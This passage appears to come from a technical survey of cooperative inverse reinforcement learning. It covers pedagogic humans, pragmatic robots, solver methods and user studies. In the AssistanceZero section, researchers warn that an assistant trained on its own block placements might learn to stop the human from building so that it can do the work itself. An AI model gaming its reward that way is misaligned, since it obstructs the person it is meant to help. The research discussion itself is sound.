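Fisac and colleagues therefore keep the structure of the teaching model but replace the learner's belief with the value of the outcome. The original CIRL paper avoided the endless recursion by assuming that both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game begins. People seldom agree with a robot in advance on what their actions will mean, so Fisac and colleagues also need a different starting assumption.

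In their version, the human sees the robot's move before choosing hers. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the best total reward the team can expect if her goal is θ, the state is s, the robot's belief is b, and the two take actions aᴴ and aᴿ now. The solution has four parts.

1. **The human chooses by value, with some noise.** She takes action aᴴ with probability π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)). Q includes everything the robot will do later.
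2. **The robot updates its belief using the same rule.** Its new belief is b′(θ) ∝ π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) × b(θ). This is Bayes' rule, with a pedagogic human in place of a literal one.
3. **The robot picks the action with the highest expected value.** It does not know θ or what she will do next, so it chooses the aᴿ that maximizes the sum of Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × π_H(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) × b(θ) over all her possible actions and goals.
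4. **A Bellman equation ties the turns together.** An equation of this kind splits the value of acting now into the immediate reward and the expected value of what follows:

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, b′, a′ᴴ, a′ᴿ; θ)]

Here s′ is the next state, b′ is the belief from part 2, a′ᴿ is the robot's next choice from part 3, and a′ᴴ is the human's noisy reply to it from part 1.

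To compute its updated belief b′, the robot needs the probability of the human's action under each goal, which depends on Q. But Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on b′. The robot therefore has to find the values and the belief update together, whereas in an ordinary POMDP it could update its belief without knowing any values.

Fisac and colleagues do this by working backwards. On the last turn nothing follows, so Q is just the reward. On each earlier turn, they look for a fixed point between the values and the robot's way of interpreting her actions. (Malik and colleagues later found a much faster method.)

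### A wait that means soup

Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

In the simplest case, the human wants soup and the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it thinks she may be leaving the spinach for it to add, and it doesn't infer that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew that the robot was unsure, would have added the spinach. It concludes that she wants soup and finishes the meal with her. She takes the same actions with both robots, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her differently.

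A simpler version shows how the fixed point works. She either adds spinach or waits, and then the robot finishes one of the meals. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot is 90% sure she wants salad, and β = 5.

Start by guessing that the robot will make soup if she waits and salad if she adds spinach. Then waiting is worth 1 to someone who wants soup and 0 to someone who wants salad, and adding spinach is worth the reverse. With β = 5, she picks the better action 99.3% of the time. If the robot sees her wait, its belief in soup becomes

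(0.1 × 0.993) / (0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.007) ≈ 0.94

So the robot makes soup, as guessed, and the guess is a fixed point. With β = 1, she would pick the better action only 73% of the time. Waiting would then raise the robot's belief that she wants soup from 10% to 23%, so it would still make salad and the guess would not be a fixed point. Waiting can work as a signal only if she picks the better action reliably enough for a wait to change what the robot makes.

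Waiting has a different meaning in Malik and colleagues' sandwich-and-soup kitchen. In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. If she were cooking alone, doing nothing would waste a turn. Here, the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, but only because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

### Four recipes

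Fisac and colleagues then solved a game with four recipes, in which the robot starts with no idea which one the human wants. They compared a literal human and a literal robot with a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot. The numbers are the probability that the pair cooks the right meal:

| Human's rationality | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
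| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When the human is very noisy, both pairs do about as badly as if they had picked one of the four recipes at random. As she becomes more reliable, the pedagogic pair does better than the literal pair. With β = 2.5, it does about as well as the literal pair does with a perfect human. Even when she makes no mistakes, the literal pair fails 29% of the time, because some actions, like the walk on the pavement, suit more than one recipe.

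These results are a best case for the pragmatic robot, because Fisac and colleagues simulated the human with the same model the robot assumes, including how noisy her choices are. The comparison in the table also changes both players at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from her teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

Malik and colleagues separated the effect of the human's teaching from that of the robot's interpretation in a simulation of their own kitchen, also with four recipes. A perfectly rational pedagogic human got the right meal every time, both from the pragmatic robot and from a literal robot that expected a perfectly rational person. Her teaching was enough by itself, as it was in the office-supply game. The robot's interpretation matters more in cases like the soup and the blocks, where a literal robot would misread even her best signal.

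A pilot study by Malik and colleagues offers a little evidence from real people. In it, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. The researchers told them which robot expected teaching and which would only observe. With two, three or four possible recipes, the robots did about equally well. With five, the pragmatic robot did significantly better, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it overall. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary, and most participants had a technical background, so it shows at most that some people give a pragmatic robot the information it needs.

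### More than one code

A fixed point guarantees that the two players' rules fit each other, but a game can have several fixed points. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a blue button and a red button, and a robot that can fetch a blue or a red object. She could press blue for the blue object and red for the red one. But if she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should fetch red when she does. Both codes are equilibria, and either works perfectly if both players use it.

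Some equilibria are worse than others, as in the lava example. The stripped-down soup and salad game has a second fixed point, in which the robot makes salad whatever the human does and adds the spinach itself if she hasn't. Her choice makes no difference to the meal, so the robot learns nothing when she waits. Averaged over what she might want, this produces the right meal 90% of the time, compared with 99% when the robot takes waiting to mean she wants soup. A robot designer who computes a fixed point therefore has to check which one it is.

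Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that stand out. For example, two people who have to meet but can't discuss when might both choose noon. Matching the colours stands out in the same way. This is plausible for buttons, but it relies on human habits and isn't part of their solution. They leave the choice between equilibria as an open problem.

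*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much an appeal to focal points assumes. It scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out to a player. To guarantee that one focal point emerges, the players need the same scores, the same way of turning scores into choices, and the same tie-breaking habits, such as preferring the option that is unique, central or extreme. A person and a robot have no obvious reason to share all of these unless someone designs the robot to match the person.

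Another approach is to choose the code by starting from literal behaviour. Shafto and colleagues point out that their equations generally have several solutions, but that specifying how the teacher initially chooses examples is enough to select one. In the grass example, the rounds of reasoning began with a literal human who avoids forbidden grass, so pavement could only come to mean "off limits". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise treat the literal human as the focal point. They prove that a single round of reasoning, from the literal human to the pragmatic robot, reaches an optimal equilibrium in games where this round gives each goal its own signals and signalling does not reduce the human's reward. Their block game meets both conditions.

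Buttons are harder, because pressing one does nothing useful by itself. If a literal human would press either button at random, the buttons start out meaningless, and further rounds of reasoning never give them meaning. Both players need to share some initial association between the colours to break the tie.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, prove that small differences in the players' starting assumptions lead to small differences in how they teach and interpret. Their analysis shows that this guarantee weakens as the players choose more decisively (measured by a number λ).

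In the button example, suppose the person and the robot both start with a slight lean towards matching colours, 55% to 45%. With λ = 20, their shared code becomes nearly fixed and the robot fetches the right object 96% of the time. If the robot instead starts with an equally slight lean towards opposite colours, it fetches the right object only 4% of the time. With λ = 1, the robot is right only about half the time whether or not the two agree, so the disagreement hardly matters, but the buttons are almost useless.

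## Can such a game be solved, and must the human be rational for it?

One way to avoid mismatched codes is to choose both players' policies together before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this to turn a CIRL game into a planning problem for a single agent, which standard methods can solve if the game is very small. Their solution assumes that the human follows her part of the plan without mistakes. Later methods handle much larger games and more realistic human behavior, but they all need some description of how the human chooses her actions.

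### One coordinator for two players

A hypothetical coordinator sees the state of the kitchen and everything each player has done, as both players do, but doesn't know the human's goal. At each step, it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists one action for every goal she might have. For example, it might tell the robot to prepare meat and the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich or tomatoes if she wants soup. She follows the rule for her own goal, and the coordinator learns something from what she did.

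The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see part of the state, so it faces a POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a goal. For any pair of policies in the CIRL game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward, so solving the POMDP produces the best pair. In cooperative games where both players keep making private observations, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player might have seen, and general algorithms can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is the goal, which the human learns at the start.

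The reduction also shows that the robot doesn't need to remember the full history of moves. The coordinator chose the human's rule, so when she takes tomatoes, it knows which goals would have led her to do so. It rules out the others and rescales its belief. If two different sequences of moves leave the same food on the counter and the same belief about her goal, any given instructions lead to each possible future with the same probability in both cases, so the same instructions are best in both. The robot has seen the same events as the coordinator and can hold the same belief. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, plus θ for the human.

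This assumes that the two players coordinate perfectly before she learns her goal, and that she then follows the rules exactly. If she wants soup and the rule is to take tomatoes, but she takes bread by mistake, the coordinator permanently rules out soup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person this way, but suggest that the solutions might help train people as teachers.

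### Too many rules

The coordinator also has a huge number of options. If the human has |Aᴴ| actions and |Θ| possible goals, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| different rules. The coordinator can combine each rule with any of the robot's actions, which gives

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

joint actions. With 4 goals and 6 actions for each player, that makes 6⁴ × 6 = 7,776 at every step. A fifth goal raises the number to 46,656.

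Planning ahead makes this worse, because a plan must also specify what to do next after each action she might take. In a kitchen with two recipes and two ingredients, each player has three actions (either ingredient or nothing). The coordinator has 27 joint actions and 27⁴, or about 530,000, two-step plans. With four recipes, it has 243 joint actions and about 3.5 billion two-step plans. A solver can discard many of these along the way, but their number grows so quickly that the method soon becomes unusable.

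### Finding her best action from the robot's plan

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. The human knows both the state and her goal, so if the solver knows what the robot will do in response to each of her actions, it can calculate which action is best for her. Standard POMDP solvers work backwards from the last step, which means that they have already valued the robot's possible follow-up plans when they reach an earlier step. The method uses those values as follows:

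1. Take one possible plan σ for the robot. It consists of an action now, aᴿ, and a follow-up plan σ(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ that the human might take.
2. Suppose that her goal is θ, and work out what each of her actions is worth: Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′, σ(aᴴ); θ). The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is the value of the follow-up plan from there.
3. Assume that she takes the best action. The value of the robot's plan under that goal is then V(s, σ; θ) = r(s; θ) + γ × max Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ), where the maximum is over her actions.
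4. Repeat this for every goal and every plan. The robot chooses the plan with the highest average value, weighting each goal by its belief b(θ).

Step 3 removes the need to search through all the rules. Once the solver has fixed the robot's plan, the human's reward when she wants soup depends on what she does when she wants soup, not on what she would have done if she had wanted a sandwich. The solver can therefore find her best action for each goal separately. With 4 goals and 6 actions, it compares 24 values instead of 1,296 rules, leaving only the robot's six actions to choose between.

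Because the players share a reward, the human picks the same actions the coordinator would have picked for her. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that each step of planning takes less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

For example, in the stripped-down soup-or-salad game, the robot starts 90% sure that she wants salad. One plan is to make soup if she waits and salad if she adds spinach. Her best action is then to wait if she wants soup and add spinach if she wants salad, so she always gets the right meal and the plan is worth 1. Another plan is to make salad whatever she does, which is worth 0.9. The remaining plans are worth at most 0.9, because spinach spoils the soup. The solver picks the first plan, avoiding the poorer equilibrium in which the robot learns nothing from her.

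### A human who makes mistakes

The calculation assumes that she is rational only in step 3, when it takes the maximum. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one:

V(s, σ; θ) = r(s; θ) + γ × Σ π_H(aᴴ | Q_H) × Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ)

The choice rule π_H can be the Boltzmann rule that Fisac and colleagues built into their equations, or another rule, such as taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Changing the rule does not change the amount of computation required.

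The human's mistakes can change which plan is best for the robot. In the soup-or-salad game, interpreting her signal is better than always making salad when β = 5, but not when β = 1. The two plans are equally good when β is about 2.2, where she picks the right signal 90% of the time. She doesn't have to be perfectly rational for the robot to use her signals, but in this game they have to be more reliable than the robot's initial guess.

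The method still excludes many human errors. It requires the human's choice to depend on the values of her actions, so it cannot model someone who always starts with bread out of habit. A designer can sometimes add a habit to the rewards, but only if they know about it. In one test, Malik and colleagues represent a fondness for waiting by giving the human an extra reward of 0.25 for each turn she waits.

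The values are also calculated as if she correctly predicts how the robot will respond. If she thinks it will interpret waiting as a request for salad, but it will make soup, her choice can be rational given that belief and still send the wrong signal. The Boltzmann rule cannot represent this mistake because it always gives the action that is actually better a higher probability.

She must also know what she wants. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Their human repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how rewarding each one is by trying it. The robot sees her choices but not her rewards. A human who does better alone does not necessarily do better with the robot's help, because a different way of choosing can tell the robot more about the rewards she has received.

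### Faster solutions, and the teaching in them

Malik and colleagues first compared the old and new methods in a kitchen with two ingredients. These are the times each took to find the best policy for the robot:

| Possible recipes | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
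| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. With a third ingredient added, the old method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

Larger games need approximate solvers, and Malik and colleagues adapted two. One plans for a representative sample of beliefs. Within an hour, its standard version found no plan of any value in a kitchen with five ingredients, while the adapted version reached the maximum possible value with five, six and seven ingredients.

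The other solver simulates many possible futures at random. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the adapted version averaged 0.63, against 0.43 for the standard one and 0.51 for a stronger competitor. Results varied a lot between runs, so this comparison is less convincing than the others. The adapted solver also handled a game in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns controlling the rover, and only the scientist knows which rocks are valuable. When the rover could take more than one step per turn, the two older solvers ran out of memory.

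In the larger solutions, the human taught the robot in ways that nobody had programmed. The example of the human who waits to show that she wants a sandwich comes from one of these solutions. In kitchens with three ingredients, the optimal pair always prepared the right meal, while a literal human and a literal robot failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also tested a robot that wrongly expected the human to be perfectly rational. This robot and a human who tried to teach it but sometimes made mistakes made the right meal 96% of the time, compared with 97% when the robot expected those mistakes. In this cooking task, it hardly mattered whether the robot knew that the human makes mistakes, provided that she was trying to teach it.

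### The limit on efficient solutions

The new method removes the explosion in the number of rules for the human, but the robot's plan still needs a response to each of her actions. If each player has six actions, the robot has 6⁶ = 46,656 possible plans for responding to her next move. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found that extra ingredients slowed the exact solver much more than extra recipes did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider such planning too slow for a robot to do while it works, so they look for games that a single round of reasoning can solve.

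Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the difficulty is unavoidable in general. Suppose that the human has a few buttons that only send signals, and that each of the robot's actions would satisfy some of her possible preferences. The robot can assign one action to each button. The best policy chooses the actions that together satisfy the largest number of her possible preferences, which is a hard problem called maximum coverage. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward in every such game, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. Particular games can be much easier, as the kitchens were.

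Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show how to reach that 63%. Their game repeats a single exchange T times, with a preference that can change each time. They measure success by the regret

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward earned)

where both rewards are totals over all T rounds, and hindsight determines the best pair.

Like Malik and colleagues, they begin by noting that the human's best action for each preference follows from the robot's policy, so they only need to search for a good robot policy. Each extra response available to the robot adds less value when it already has many others. Known algorithms can use these diminishing returns to find a good policy without checking every policy.

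The players must then reach that policy separately. The human runs the search on the preferences she has had so far and plays her part of the resulting pair of policies. The robot doesn't know which pair she chose, so it treats each of her actions as a separate trial-and-error problem and learns which response brings the most reward. This works if she rarely changes her policy and the robot adapts quickly when she does.

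Their regret then grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook in which sequences of her actions stand for robot policies, she can announce each change. Regret then grows in proportion to √T, the best possible rate. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000.

These guarantees are strong, but they depend on strict assumptions about the human. She must run a prescribed algorithm, so she is not noisily rational. Her preferences can change, but not in response to earlier play. If an adversary could choose her preferences based on that play, the players could lose a fixed amount in every round. With three possible preferences and only two signals, that loss can be at least one sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long they play.

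### A model of the human learned from people

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid solving for both policies at once by fixing the human's policy and looking for the assistant's best response. Even then, their Minecraft game has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any solver to check one by one, and a player can have more than 20,000 possible actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Its reward depended partly on the human's actions, and early in training the blocks it placed were usually wrong, so the clearest lesson was that placing blocks lowered its reward. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building in order to do the work itself.

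The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and chooses actions that lead to good ones. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the house than the human did alone.

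The choice of simulated human mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human, some based on rewards and some on recordings of five people building houses. The table shows four of them, with each model's error in predicting what real people did when they had an assistant (lower is better).

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
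|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Close to optimal | 6.5 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded people | 2.0 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 2.2 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two rational models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Pure imitation predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all the other models. Models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and the two rational models produced the worst. In this game, the human does not have to be rational for the method to work, and assuming that she is makes the assistant less helpful.

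In a study of the best of these assistants, 16 human participants needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The study is better evidence than a simulation that uses the same human model for training and testing, although the goal was always a house and the participants could not talk to the assistant.

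Half of the recordings came from people who had a helper, so the model can learn some of the ways people respond to one. But like any fixed policy, it cannot predict how they would adapt to a different helper.

### Goals in ordinary language

People usually tell an AI assistant what they want in words, but neither Malik's solver nor AssistanceZero can handle goals in that form. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. The weighted list serves as the assistant's belief.

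The assistant must then decide whether to act or ask a question. It simulates the answers the user might give, estimates how well it could act after each one, and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. The assistant plans about one exchange ahead, far less than a full solution of the game would require.

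In a test on household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit.

The human in this game is also a fixed policy, this time a language model instructed to act like a user with a particular intention. This simulated user answers the assistant's questions and, in the version with corrections, either accepts or corrects its actions. The users in the tests were language models too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made them different from the model inside the assistant so that it could not simply predict a copy of itself, but real people may give less helpful answers.

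## Is it safer to assume that people teach or that they simply act?

A designer rarely knows whether people will teach the robot, simply do the task, or do some of each. Milli and Dragan therefore ask which assumption does more harm when it is wrong.

Their grass example shows both possible mistakes. When the human walks on the pavement, the literal robot becomes 2/3 sure that the grass is off limits, and the pragmatic robot becomes certain. The literal robot infers too little if the human is pedagogic, while the pragmatic robot infers too much if the human is literal.

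### What the two mistakes cost

Suppose the robot must later cross the same park. It can use the grass, avoid it, or ask first. Asking always loses 1 point. If the robot doesn't ask, it loses 6 points for avoiding grass that is fine to walk on or for walking on grass that is off limits, and none for choosing correctly.

If the robots see her on the grass, both of them use it. If they see her on the pavement, the literal robot expects avoiding the grass to cost 6 × 1/3 = 2 points, so it asks. The pragmatic robot is certain, so it avoids the grass without asking. These are the average costs for each pairing, with even odds that the grass is fine:

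| Human | Robot | Cost if grass is off limits | Cost if grass is fine | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pragmatic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pedagogic | literal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| literal | literal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| literal | pragmatic | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Inferring too little costs the literal robot some unnecessary questions. Inferring too much costs the pragmatic robot more, because it acts on its mistake.

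### A ranking for every shared-payoff game

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Writing U(human, robot) for that payoff,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot cannot do better with her.
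2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with her.

The proof holds only if the human and the robot share a payoff. If the human had a payoff of her own, her gain in line 2 could be the robot's loss. The payoff can be either the reward from the task or the accuracy of the robot's guess.

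To give a best response, each robot needs an exact model of the human it expects, including her errors, and a correct prior over her goals. The proof requires much less of the human, who can be irrational in any way that still satisfies line 2.

The inequalities allow ties. In the office-supply game, for example, the literal and pragmatic robots give the same replies, so it makes no difference which one the human has.

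A designer chooses the robot but not the human. The ranking implies that the pragmatic robot is at least as good for pedagogic people and that the literal robot is at least as good for literal people. The literal robot has the better worst case, since its payoff never falls below U(literal, literal). But if some people teach and others don't, the ranking doesn't determine which robot does better on average. In the park, the pragmatic robot loses fewer points on average when more than 60% of people teach. If the penalty for wrongly avoiding the grass were 4 points instead of 6, a third of them teaching would be enough.

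### Real teachers on the coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, who had recruited 60 people to play either only for themselves or while also teaching a learner. Each robot began by treating all eight possible reward functions as equally likely, watched a demonstration, and then chose the most probable function.

The literal robot expected a noisily rational person who cared only about her own points. The pragmatic robot expected someone who maximizes a modified reward at each step:

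r′ = r + κ × (the literal robot's new belief in the true θ − its old belief in the true θ)

The number κ sets how much she cares about teaching. If orange tiles are safe, stepping onto one makes the literal robot more confident of the true reward function, so she earns a bonus for a step that brings her no closer to the goal. The settings came from a later study by Ho's group, which had found that they gave the best qualitative match to people's demonstrations. The pragmatic robot therefore used a model that psychologists had already tuned to this kind of behaviour.

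The pragmatic robot did worst with people who played only for themselves. As the ranking predicts, it was significantly less accurate with them than the literal robot was with people who were trying to teach. But the expected benefit of pragmatic interpretation did not appear with people who were trying to teach. The literal robot was slightly more accurate with them than the pragmatic robot was, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot should interpret teachers literally.

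When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one. Its poorer performance with real participants therefore came from the difference between the model and how people behaved.

### People who teach some of the time

One possible difference is that some people in the teaching group were not teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model fitted 89.7% of those who played only for themselves better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to teach. In a simulation where 70% of the humans were pedagogic and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

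People might also switch between teaching and acting within a single demonstration. To represent this, Milli and Dragan mixed the two models at every step:

π(a | s; θ) = α × π_pedagogic(a | s; θ) + (1 − α) × π_literal(a | s; θ)

The value of α that best fitted the whole teaching group was 0.5. When every simulated human used that value, the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 90% only when each simulated human used the α of a particular participant. These individual values tended to cluster in two groups, so the group value represented individuals poorly.

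Mixing as little as 1% of either model into the other fitted the data far better than using the other alone. This is probably because the probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a model can fit a whole demonstration poorly if it assigns a near-zero probability to a single step. Suppose someone takes a step to which the pedagogic model assigns a probability of 0.0001 and the literal model 0.5. Mixing in 1% of the literal model raises the probability of that step about fiftyfold and lowers the probability of any other step by at most 1%. Such a step can badly mislead a pragmatic robot that relies on the pedagogic model alone.

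Mixed behaviour doesn't explain the whole result, though. In the simulations, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy still did better than the literal robot, but with real people it did not. The participants must have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. They prefer the literal robot mainly because it seemed to cope better with these unknown departures. The inference is reasonable, but it comes from one data set on small grids, and the participants believed they were teaching a person.

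### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot the mixture model, which describes people better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They explain how this can happen with an abstract example, which is easier to follow with drinks in place of the symbols.

A robot watches nine people, each of whom wants either tea or coffee. Each person picks up one object. A teapot is only for tea, a grinder is only for coffee, and a cup suits both.

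| | Teapot | Cup | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who want coffee | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models both predict that someone who wants tea takes the teapot with probability 2/3 and a cup with probability 1/3. For someone who wants coffee, model 1 gives the cup 1/3 and the grinder 2/3, which matches the data. Model 2 reverses these two probabilities.

Model 1 predicts the nine observed choices better than model 2. It assigns them a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ that model 2 assigns.

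The robot now has to infer what each person wants, starting from even odds. The teapot and the grinder leave no doubt under either model, so only the three cups matter. With model 1, a cup is equally likely to mean tea or coffee, and the probability the robot gives to the three correct answers together is (1/2)³ = 1/8. With model 2, a cup means coffee with probability 2/3. Two of the three people with cups do want coffee, so the probability is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is higher. (Milli and Dragan print an extra factor of 2/3 here, which would reverse the result, but the corrected figure supports their claim.)

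Model 2 does better because its error happens to offset the robot's false assumption that tea and coffee are equally popular. Six of the nine people want coffee. If the robot started from the correct odds of two to one for coffee, model 1 would also take a cup to mean coffee with probability 2/3, while model 2 would overshoot to 4/5 and do worse. A more accurate model of behaviour can therefore make inferences worse when another of the robot's assumptions is wrong.

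A designer could instead choose the model that infers goals best. Milli and Dragan note that this model is harder to compute, because the probability of each goal depends on what the model predicts for all the others. They also suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines how accurate a robot's model of the human must be for it to infer the right rewards. In a later talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan described theoretical results showing that a tiny error in the wrong part of the model can lead to a catastrophic error in the inferred reward. But a better model guarantees a better inference if the logarithm of the probability of the human's behaviour is a concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that one action cannot be strong evidence for two very different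 goals while being evidence against everything in between. Dragan thinks that real behaviour probably breaks this condition, but only slightly, and concludes that improving models of people is likely to help. This is a more hopeful view than the 2019 experiment suggests.

### Artificial teachers

Other experiments have found clear benefits from pragmatic learning. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained one simulated robot arm to teach another to arrange three blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block over to the other two, the learner could think the goal is to have blue next to red. A pedagogic teacher moves the green block to the blue one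 instead.

The pedagogic teacher practised by trying to infer its own goal from its own movements, and earned an extra reward when it succeeded. In situations where two goals were easy to confuse, it gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. The pragmatic learner practised in the same way on its own movements. The table shows how often each learner then inferred the teacher's goal correctly:

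| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| ordinary | pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| pedagogic | literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| pedagogic | pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

Pragmatic learning helped a great deal when there were few demonstrations, even if the teacher was not pedagogic. According to Milli and Dragan's ranking, a pragmatic robot should never do better than a literal one when the human is literal. The results don't contradict their proof, because these learners are not best responses to any teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that the learner has no model of the teacher's policy. It interprets a demonstration by inferring which goal would have led it to make the same movements itself, and "pragmatic" here means that it has learned to make its own goals easier to tell apart.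 The experiment shows that this is a good way to train a learner, but not that a robot should assume people are teaching it.

### People who can see the robot's guess

Two experiments with real people address the question more directly. In both, a person gives a computer examples of text, and the computer has to find the pattern she has in mind. Each pattern is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings such as "three digits, a hyphen and four digits". If she types 123-7890, a pattern that matches every string fits her example but is useless. A pragmatic program takes into account which example she would have chosen for each pattern.

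Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, had 30 people use example strings to convey 350 patterns of zeros and ones to a program. When participants could give only strings that fitted the pattern, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic program and 51% with the literal one. With the literal program, they had to resort to strings that did not fit, which they found mentally taxing. The pragmatic program was the choice of 86.6% of participants.

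The exact calculation is too slow for a larger set of patterns. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated conversations between a pedagogic user and a pragmatic program and condensed the results into one fixed ranking of all the patterns. The program then picks the highest-ranked pattern that fits the user's examples. In a study with eight people, it found the right pattern 93.75% of the time, compared with 65.63% for a literal program.

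Pragmatic interpretation did much better here than on the tile data. One reason may be that typing an example only informs the program, so people have no other task to distract them from teaching. The program also makes a new guess after every example, so a person whose first example misleads it can try another. The participants on the tiles could not correct a robot in this way.

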